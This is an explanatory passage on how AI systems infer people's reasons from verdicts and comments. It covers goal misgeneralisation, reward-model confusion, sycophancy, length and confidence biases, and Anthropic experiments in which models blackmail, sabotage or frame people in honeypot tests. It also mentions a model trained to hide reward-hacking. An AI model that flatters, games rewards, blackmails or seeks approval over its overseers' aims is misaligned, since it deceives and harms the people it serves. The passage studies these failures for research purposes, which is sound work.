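1. Turn the statement into a rule that predicts verdicts. If the overseer says "because it's short", ask whether being short is enough.
2. List the rival rules that fit the record, along with influences the overseer might not notice, such as a draft's place in the queue.
3. Write new drafts on which the stated rule and its rivals disagree, changing one property at a time, and record what each rule predicts.
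4. Mix these with ordinary drafts and wait a few days before sending them. An overseer who has just said that length matters may try to be consistent.
5. Update the probabilities. If the verdicts go against the statement, show the overseer those drafts and ask again.

With the earlier numbers, the probability of *short* rises to 70% when the overseer names it as their reason. If they then approve a short, unsourced draft and reject a long, sourced one, it rises to 97%. If they instead approve both drafts, *short* falls to 41% and *either* overtakes it at 53%, so one contrary verdict is enough to put the overseer's explanation in doubt, but more are needed to replace it.

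A mismatch between stated reasons and verdicts doesn't show which is wrong. The shoppers would presumably not have wanted position to count, and an overseer who learns that they approve more drafts late in the day may call those approvals mistakes. An agent that only has to predict verdicts should learn the effect of the time of day. If it has to serve the overseer's aims, it should probably go by the stated reasons, but doing so relies on one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't supply.

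### A robot that names what it is unsure about

The agent can also use words to ask for better demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with the example of a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee past a laptop. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but the distance to the laptop varies between demonstrations. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to pay attention to it.

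The usual model of noisy choice has one β for the whole demonstration. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the movement $\tau$, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about the feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it. When $\beta_i$ is zero, every value of $\theta_i$ fits the demonstrations equally well, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't help the agent estimate $\theta_i$.

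Their robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were attending to them. It finds the most likely set of neglected features, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. When it learns from both sets of demonstrations, it gives the named features a high β in the new ones and a low β in the old ones.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. They all knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the second, it first showed how it would do the task. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The named feature was always the right one, so the experiment tested the effect of the request but not whether the robot could identify the feature.

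| Condition | Change in reward, as a share of the possible range |
|---|---|
| Just asks | −1.8% |
| Shows its own attempt | −1.6% |
| Names the feature | +2.1% |

The differences between the last row and the other two are statistically significant, but they depend on how the robot learned from the demonstrations. It gave the features different values of β only in the last condition. Without that weighting, the same demonstrations led to a loss of 1.7%. When the robot used the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So most of the benefit came from knowing what the person was attending to, which the robot could reasonably assume because it had asked. Asking still helped, but less directly than if it had led to better demonstrations.

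When the robot named a feature, people did change what they showed it. They overwhelmingly reported concentrating on that feature, whereas people who had watched the robot's own attempt often misidentified the problem. But the people who were told the feature also gave demonstrations that were looser on the features the robot hadn't mentioned.

The named feature also varied more, which nobody had intended. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance by bringing the arm closer than before, while others kept it as far away as they could. The request identified the feature but not what the robot needed to know about it. An assistant that says "I'm unsure about length" could cause the same confusion. The question "Would you approve a long reply if it had a source?" is harder to misread.

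Asking this way didn't noticeably reduce people's workload. Five people preferred the named feature, five preferred to see the robot's attempt, and two preferred the plain request. Some of those who liked seeing the attempt said it gave them a concrete movement to fix.

### Training language models on comments

Language models offer a larger test of whether words are better than scores, since they can learn from thousands of comments. In the method from *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, where a model learns to write responses that would draw a given comment, the model approximates

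$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, o)$$

where $x$ is the task, $o$ the response, $c$ the comment and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training. This is Bayes' rule again, with responses in place of overseers' rules.

Another language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the comments and gave the scores for comparison. The trained model, which has seven billion parameters, averaged 27.0% on five sets of mathematics problems before training. Training on comments raised this to 38.7%, and GRPO, a standard method that uses only scores, raised it to 38.4%. In a separate comparison, the model reached 32.8% with casual comments in the style of ordinary users and 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer.

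Based on these results, comments are about as good as scores for getting the model to answer correctly. Comments also teach the model which properties go with which remarks. It solved 68.5% of one set of problems when the requested comment was fully positive and 17.1% when the comment was fully negative. A comment that mentioned superfluous code made it include code in 74% of its answers.

The same ability caused trouble when answers were praised for being concise. The model wrote shorter answers to get that praise, received it, and learned to write even shorter ones, until training became unstable. It treated brevity, which had been a merit of some correct answers, as a reason for approval in itself. Filtering out comments about length gave steadier results.

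Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined scores with natural language feedback in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They first trained a model on scores alone until it stopped improving, when it still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. They then gave it natural language feedback on those failures and let it try again.

| Feedback on the failed answer | Questions it then solved |
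|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", with the right final answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique | 55.4% |

Knowing the right answer helped no more than knowing the old one was wrong. The critique could show where the reasoning had failed, which fits the theoretical result that feedback on the first wrong step makes learning much faster.

Their training method, Critique-GRPO, builds on this. When all of the model's answers to a question are wrong, the model revises them using critiques, then learns from the originals and a selection of the revisions, with ordinary scores for both. Across eight tests, one model averaged 47.1% with Critique-GRPO and 42.7% with the best method that used scores alone. For a stronger model, the averages were 68.3% and 64.5%. The stronger model kept much of its gain when it wrote its own critiques, so that part of the gain didn't depend on a more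 capable critic supplying the answers.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the critiques. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, learning from a randomly chosen revision added only 0.6 points. Choosing better revisions added another 0.7, and giving extra weight to the parts of a revision that the model would have been unlikely to write added 3.1. Those later steps depend on the critiques having produced good revisions, so the 0.6 probably understates their contribution.

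Both experiments measured whether the model found acceptable answers, mostly to problems with a definite solution. An overseer's preference for short or sourced replies can't be checked against a definite solution. Testing whether a model learns such preferences from comments would require training it on comments about one set of drafts, then testing it on drafts where the possible reasons for the overseer's approval would lead to different judgments.

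## Checking whether an agent has learned the wrong reason

Suppose the overseer uses the *sourced* rule, but the assistant has learned to send short replies. In the drafts it learned from, nearly every short reply had a source and almost none of the long ones did. Length is also easier to detect, because a simple program can count words, while telling whether a link supports an answer takes some understanding. So the assistant comes to rely on length, and the overseer keeps approving its replies.

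Suppose that 2% of the drafts are either short without sources or long with sources, and that the overseer presses the wrong button 5% of the time. The *sourced* rule then predicts 95% of verdicts correctly, and the *short* rule predicts 93.2%. In a test on 200 drafts, the rules make different predictions for only about four, and a designer could easily attribute the verdicts on those four to the overseer's mistakes. Suppose the company then gives the assistant a tool that finds sources for long replies, and the rules now make different predictions for half the drafts. The *sourced* rule still predicts 95% of verdicts correctly, but the *short* rule predicts only 50%.

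Researchers call a property like length in this example a spurious feature, because it accompanies the real reason without being part of it. Relying on a spurious feature is causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens as an agent learns a reward function.

In the example above, nearly all the verdicts were correct and the assistant understood what each one meant, but it extended them wrongly to new cases. Its approval will drop once the overseer sees enough of those cases. Learning a wrong reason in this way differs from misreading the signal. An assistant that takes "getting closer" to mean "acceptable" has misread the signal and needs a better feedback model. Learning a wrong reason also differs from exploiting a known flaw in the signal. If the overseer never clicks on links, an assistant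 that makes up links will keep its approval, and the solution is to correct the verdicts.

An agent that has learned the wrong reason may still be competent. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why this needs a different remedy from incompetence. An agent that plans ahead will make fewer mistakes if it gets better at predicting the results of its actions. But if it is wrong about which results are good, better predictions only help it reach the wrong ones.

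### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. In the arcade game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies as well as before.

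Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game, where a mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within an area around the corner during training, but the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

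In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward was consistent with either.

An agent can also mistake a means for the goal. In one game, an agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless.

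Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it correlates with the real one in training and is easier to learn, because it uses simpler features or offers more frequent rewards. Their agents received the correct reward throughout training, so a correct reward does not prevent this error.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) links the failure to what training optimises. Training usually aims for a high average reward. If 2% of levels separate the coin from the end of the level, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most about 2% of the average, and training may not correct such a small loss. It did in CoinRun, but this isn't guaranteed. Minimising the agent's worst regret instead focuses training on the levels it handles worst. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when an agent approximately maximises average reward,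 but not when it approximately minimises its worst expected regret. In experiments on simple grids, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst expected regret. They also need a supply of levels in which the two goals require different behaviour.

### Accurate reward models and useless robots

An agent often learns from a reward model, a program that has learned from people's verdicts how to score behaviour. The reward model can pick up the wrong reason before the agent starts learning. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem. The researchers used a known reward function to generate 52,326 comparisons between trajectories in three simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained a reward model on the comparisons,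 tested it on new ones, and trained a robot to maximise the model's scores.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models also scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so the fault lay in the learned rewards and not in the robots' ability to pursue them.

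In the feeding task, the robot should bring a spoon to the person's mouth. If the mouth is at position 0 and positions in front of it are positive, moving the spoon from 20 cm to 5 cm lowers both its distance from the mouth and its position number. Nearly all the training trajectories stayed in front of the face, so rewarding a small distance and rewarding a low position number fitted them about equally well. The reward model learned to reward a low position number, which gives a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth (−10) a higher score than one 5 cm in front of it (+5), and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

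Tien and colleagues also removed inputs that had nothing to do with the true reward, such as the speed of the robot's joints. The robot then did drastically better on the reaching task, and the more of these inputs they left in, the worse it did. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was consistently a poor guide to how well the robot would perform, and higher accuracy sometimes went with worse performance. Held-out comparisons resemble the training data, but a robot that maximises a score may end up behaving in ways that no one ever compared.

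### Flattery learned from approval

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants and asked whether human approval was a cause. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model then predicted the workers' choices from those features:

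$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight, and σ is the logistic curve. The model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance of approval by more than about 6%.

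Sharma and colleagues also wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive, flattering reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually beat the flattering reply, but lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human judges without internet access also generally preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The flattering replies were the best of 4,096 attempts, so this tests how judges handle very persuasive flattery.

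*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the claim that people simply reward agreement. It examines whether the user was right as well as whether the response agreed with them. The data come from HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on responses from different models; and Community Alignment, which collects judgements from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

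| Claim made by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is much stronger when the user has a fact right than when they have a moral question wrong. People may be approving of those responses because they are correct. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model could still learn a broader link between agreement and reward. That would be a wrong reason, learned from good verdicts. In Chatbot Arena, people seem to reward agreement even with invalid moral claims, so a model that flatters them has learned what they actually approved of. More examples of mistaken users would help with the first problem, but the second calls for different judges or different instructions.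 (A language model decided which claims were valid. Its gradings matched the human majority on about 92% of the examples checked.)

Flattery can come from information about the user as well as from approval. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about the policy that training on a reward model aims for:

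$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)}$$

where $y$ is a response, $r$ its score and $k$ the strength of training. Suppose judges choose the agreeing reply over the correction 55% of the time. Under the logistic model, that gives agreement an advantage of about 0.2 in the score. A model that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time before training will agree 40% of the time when $k$ is 5, and 65% when $k$ is 10.

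Whether weak training increases or reduces flattery depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning a vote, not on how many comparisons agreement wins. Suppose agreement wins 55% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten and only 5% in the tenth. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so weak training will reduce flattery.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions that contained a mistake. For each question, the models scored 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough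 to stop training from increasing such agreement. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model under training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### Length, jargon and confidence

Reward models rely on surface features more than the people they learn from do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, then compared reward models' scores with human judgements of the same pairs of responses. The scores and judgements differed on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. The added features had a slight negative correlation with human preferences (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with the reward models' preferences (+0.36).

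The training data partly explain this. When only one of two responses used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a preference small enough that it could be a side effect of something else. But a model's strong preference for a feature isn't always a mistake. Models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

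Adding training pairs in which the padded or jargon-filled version loses reduced the overall disagreement to 32.5%. Other methods work on the model's internal representation of a response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to separate the features that cause approval from those that merely accompany it. After this training, the model's average score hardly varied with the length of a mathematical answer. *SteerRM* (2026), which presents another such method, cites a benchmark on which many reward models do little better than guessing on hard cases that control for style.

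Some attempts to correct reward models' bias towards long answers have gone too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. For each problem they had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer. An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer ones, whose makers had tried to remove this bias, penalised it and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. All five also marked down expressions of doubt, and beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

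Removing one wrong reason can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model learned from a reward model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, falling from 204 tokens (word fragments) to 170, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training did not raise confidence or lower accuracy. The model probably shortened its answers by cutting hedges first, and reward models give confident answers higher scores.

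They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. The test responses are fixed before training, so they may not include what the model writes afterwards. An assistant penalised for length might start writing "this is definitely correct" in place of an explanation, and a test set with no such responses can't reveal the change. A tester has to train a model on the corrected reward, then measure its responses for accuracy and for other features, such as confidence and flattery. Even then, the check covers only the features the tester chose to measure. None of the 30 published works on reducing bias that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to show that they had removed a bias rather than moved it.

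### Tests and their blind spots

The most direct test is to separate properties that went together in training, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. The test can miss properties that still go together, and designers can only separate the ones they think of. When the agent ran to the end of the level, it could have been heading right or heading for the tall wall there, and only further experiments confirmed that it was heading right.

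Changing one feature at a time gives a cleaner comparison, if the edit changes nothing else. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each response to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of rewriting would appear in both.

A clean edit can still mislead a tester when the prediction depends on a combination of properties. If the assistant has learned *both*, adding a source to a long reply changes nothing, and the tester might conclude that sources don't affect its predictions. But adding a source to a short reply would change the prediction from "reject" to "approve". If the assistant has learned *either*, the results are the other way round. The tester therefore needs to make the same edit to several kinds of reply.

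A designer can also train the agent several times from different random starting points. If the resulting agents behave differently on new cases, the training data didn't determine which reason they learned. But agents that behave alike may all have learned the wrong reason. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goals in repeated runs, which makes sense if one feature is easier to learn than another, because a new random start doesn't change which is easier.

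Looking inside the model can reveal that the learned reward depends on something nobody thought to test. Tien and colleagues measured how a small change in each input would change the learned reward. In the reaching task, the learned reward increased as the arm got further from the target in one direction. This method works when each input has a clear meaning, such as a distance, and is much harder to use with a language model.

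Fein and colleagues use a method suited to language models. They take the reward model's internal activity, a long list of numbers $h$, and average it over wordy answers and over concise ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$ that stands for wordiness. They then remove that direction from every response:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the scores change, the model was using the information, which is better evidence than finding that the information is there. The method reduced the effects of length and of expressed doubt, but it failed for flattery. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing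 other problems. They couldn't separate agreeing with the user from being correct, at least along the direction they tried.

Internal evidence can also mislead if it comes from the wrong part of the system. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how well the game was going, and the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone who studied only the second would have mispredicted the agent's actions.

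An agent might even hide its reason. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and hide that it did so, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others can try their own methods. Since the designers know what such a model has learned, they can tell when a test misses it.

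### Reading reasons off a set of verdicts

All these tests start with a suspicion about some property. Another approach is to have a program propose reasons from the verdicts themselves. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this for comparisons between texts. A constitution, in this context, is a list of written principles that a language model uses to judge responses. Their method works backwards from the judgements to the principles:

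1. A language model looks at each pair of texts and the verdict, and suggests principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, noting which text it favours or that it isn't relevant.
5. The program keeps the principles that agree with the verdicts most often, and drops any that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs.

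The researchers check the result by having a language model judge new pairs using only the constitution and counting how often it reproduces the original verdicts. The hardest trial used 648 human comparisons with every verdict reversed, half for writing the constitution and half for testing it. GPT-4o reproduced 61% of the reversed verdicts with the constitution and 34% without it.

The constitution made almost no difference with the original verdicts because the model already shared most people's preferences. High agreement on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that the principles are right, since the model might have reached the same verdicts without them.

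Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases. The principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the Chatbot Arena verdicts it applied to, compared with 50% for guessing. A principle favouring numbered lists matched 62.3%, but applied to fewer than half of the pairs.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead finds the features with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a neural network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method also shows which preferences a dataset can measure, given how its responses differ.

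The results varied a lot between datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the workers who labelled HH-RLHF didn't. Users of Chatbot Arena tended to vote against responses that refused a request, often in favour of toxic ones. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, a safety measure improved by 37% with no loss in general performance. This is good evidence that those examples affected what the model learned, but weaker evidence about why people voted as they did, since someone can vote against a refusal because it was rude or because they wanted the toxic answer.

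A principle can fit the verdicts without being the reason for them, just as four different rules fitted the assistant's first twenty drafts. Findeis and colleagues accept that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that their method can't show which principles the judges used. Sharma and colleagues had a similar difficulty separating agreement with views the user had stated from agreement with views the user had only implied. The two were so closely linked in their data that they reported one combined effect.

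A principle can also fit by luck when there are few verdicts. Findeis and colleagues wrote a personal constitution from one person's nine comparisons, which left none to test it on. If a program tries 400 unrelated principles on nine comparisons, and each principle has an even chance of matching any verdict, there is a 54% chance that at least one matches all nine.

Written principles are still useful when they can't be traced to the judges, because a designer can read and change them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours. It was fitted to verdicts from a language model following a constitution that explicitly discourages flattery, but the weight on flattery was still positive. When the researchers replaced that weight with a penalty, the ratings depended much less on whether users said they liked the text. In a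 reward model without named weights, someone would have had to suspect flattery and test for it to find this problem.

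## Training language models on reasons as well as verdicts

Most of the learners described so far started with a list of properties and little idea which ones people care about. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text in which people praise, complain, write policies and explain themselves, so it can represent reasons such as "customers want to check the answer" before any overseer gives it feedback. Feedback then mainly selects which of these reasons will guide its behaviour.

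Suppose a model like this takes over the assistant's job. Based on its training text about customer service, it starts with probabilities of 50% for *both*, 30% for *sourced*, 15% for *short* and 5% for *either*. A thousand more verdicts on the two usual kinds of draft would still leave these probabilities unchanged, but the probabilities are now informative because they reflect what other overseers have wanted. One rejection of a short, unsourced draft would raise *both* to 62.5% and *sourced* to 37.5%.

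A good prior also reduces the number of verdicts the model needs. Picking one reason out of a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits of information, but if the model already gives the right reason a probability of 1/8, three bits are enough.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* describes one account of how the selection works, the persona selection model. A language model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer. On this account, further training works as if it asked what sort of assistant would have written all the examples:

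$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples} \mid \text{character})\, P(\text{character})$$

This applies Bayes' rule with characters, rather than the assistant's rules, as the hypotheses. It roughly describes what training does, not the arithmetic inside the model. A character has many traits, so if the account is right, examples about one subject can change how the model behaves on a very different one.

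### Why knowing the reason may not be enough

Arguably, this knowledge solves most of the problem. An agent can't learn from verdicts alone which properties can count as reasons, or which verdicts reflect a person's goals and which reflect their mistakes. A model trained on human writing has learned the assumptions people usually make about both. It can also understand a comment like "it sounds cold" even if no designer listed tone as a possible reason. In Findeis and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o reproduced ordinary people's verdicts about as well without a list of those people's principles as with one.

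In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thought most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned", meaning roughly that their aims matched what people wanted of them. He was still very worried about future models.

One objection is that a prior learned from everybody describes the typical overseer. An overseer with unusual reasons still has to supply the missing information, and may have to supply more than it would without the prior, because the model starts out assigning fairly high probability to other reasons.

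A more serious objection is that a model that understands people can also represent more wrong reasons. "Send whatever this overseer will approve" is one of them, and it fits the overseer's mistakes as well as their good judgements. Suppose the overseer uses *sourced* but slips five times in a hundred, always by approving an unsourced reply that sounds confident. The *sourced* rule, with slips treated as random, gives that run of verdicts a probability of

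$$0.95^{95} \times 0.05^{5} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}.$$

A rule that also predicts the slips gives the verdicts a probability close to 1. The verdicts therefore favour the approval-seeking rule by about 400 million to one, which outweighs even a prior of a million to one in favour of *sourced*. Real slips are less predictable than this, and if they were completely random the advantage would disappear. But the advantage grows as the model gets better at predicting people.

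A model can also represent a reason without acting on it. Similarly, an accountant who commits fraud may know the rules better than one who doesn't. Experiments are needed to determine whether training can get a model to act on the reasons it knows, and whether including those reasons in the training data helps.

### From written principles to written reasons

Developers were putting principles in writing well before they directly tested training on reasons as well as verdicts. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise its own response using a written principle and then revise it. They trained the model on the revisions. A model then compared pairs of responses according to the principles, and those comparisons replaced human verdicts on harmfulness. The principles shaped which responses the model learned from, but the model could learn to give such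 responses without learning why they were better.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trained a model to reason about the principles behind its answers. The model first wrote out its reasoning and an answer with the text of a safety policy in its prompt. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompt and trained the model on the remaining prompt, reasoning and answer, so it had to learn to recall the relevant rules and apply them. In a further round of training, a second model that could see the policy graded answers.

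Both companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) evaluates how well models follow such documents and finds significant gaps. Anthropic's constitution also explains more than it used to. *Claude's new constitution* describes it as containing the values Anthropic wants Claude to have "and the reasons why".

### Refusing the bait, with and without reasons

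In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared training data that showed good behaviour with data that also gave reasons for it. Most of their experiments used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Their main tests, known as honeypots, give the model a goal inside a fictional organisation and an unethical way to pursue it. In one, the model's job is to serve American interests. It reads emails revealing that someone called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The other two honeypots offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Across the three, Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

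Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in the model's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats where the model had no tools. They suggest that in the honeypots, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI from ordinary text, including science fiction. In a version of the sabotage test, the model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

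Training on similar situations reduced misconduct only to 15%. Claude wrote tens of thousands of new honeypots, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model hadn't misbehaved. They also tried choosing transcripts by the score of a preference model, a reward model from the company's usual training, but that did even worse. They suspect the preference model was a poor judge of behaviour in such settings.

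The researchers then had the model write its responses with an extra instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only the transcripts with good behaviour. This time, misconduct fell to about 3%.

Two of their transcripts illustrate the difference. In the one without the instruction, an AI that inspects boats has a chance to sabotage a rival program. It goes through its goals and the rival's safety record, then briefly adds that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the one with the instruction, an AI that could alter its performance data works through why that would be falsification, says the measure is unfair, and decides to object through proper channels. Both refuse, but the second spends much more of its answer explaining why.

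In the most efficient data, a user faced a dilemma and asked the model for advice, rather than the model facing one itself. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval, because attacks move faster than staff can respond. An earlier automated response had cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold, says the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

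| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals of the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that reason about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals that reason about values | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on other people's dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a dataset about 28 times its size, although it resembled the test much less. Most of its effect depended on the last step in writing it, in which a fresh copy of Claude read each transcript alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

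The honeypot score alone could have misled the researchers, because training on refusals lowered it without lowering misconduct on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on that audit. Similarly, among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on artificial honeypots, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them. A narrow habit of avoiding misconduct in stories like the honeypots would explain both results. The assistant's *short* rule failed in the same way once long replies began to have sources.

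### Documents and stories about good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution as a body of knowledge. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discussed the constitution, quoted it or were merely set in a world where it existed. Some criticized it. The researchers trained a model on these documents before any training as a chat assistant.

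Training on a large set of documents that included stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The higher starting rate is for a different model at an earlier stage of training, on the blackmail test alone.) The rate kept falling as the set grew, up to the largest size tested in this comparison, about 350 million tokens. None of the documents was written to resemble the honeypots.

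The researchers also turned some of the same material into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers. Models trained on these conversations recalled the constitution less well than models trained on the documents, and made up more about it. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts mostly from documents, and that the conversations may teach it that assistants tend to invent answers to such questions.

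Models that recalled more of the constitution's text also tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less, which is some evidence that they had done more than memorise it. But their answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" still differed, even in Opus 4.5. On the persona account, a model can know in detail what a character values without fully taking on the character.

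The stories let the researchers show a decision and the thinking behind it. A narrator could describe an AI setting boundaries, coping with criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know what the stories need to contain. They wanted the stories to show something like good mental health, but any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well.

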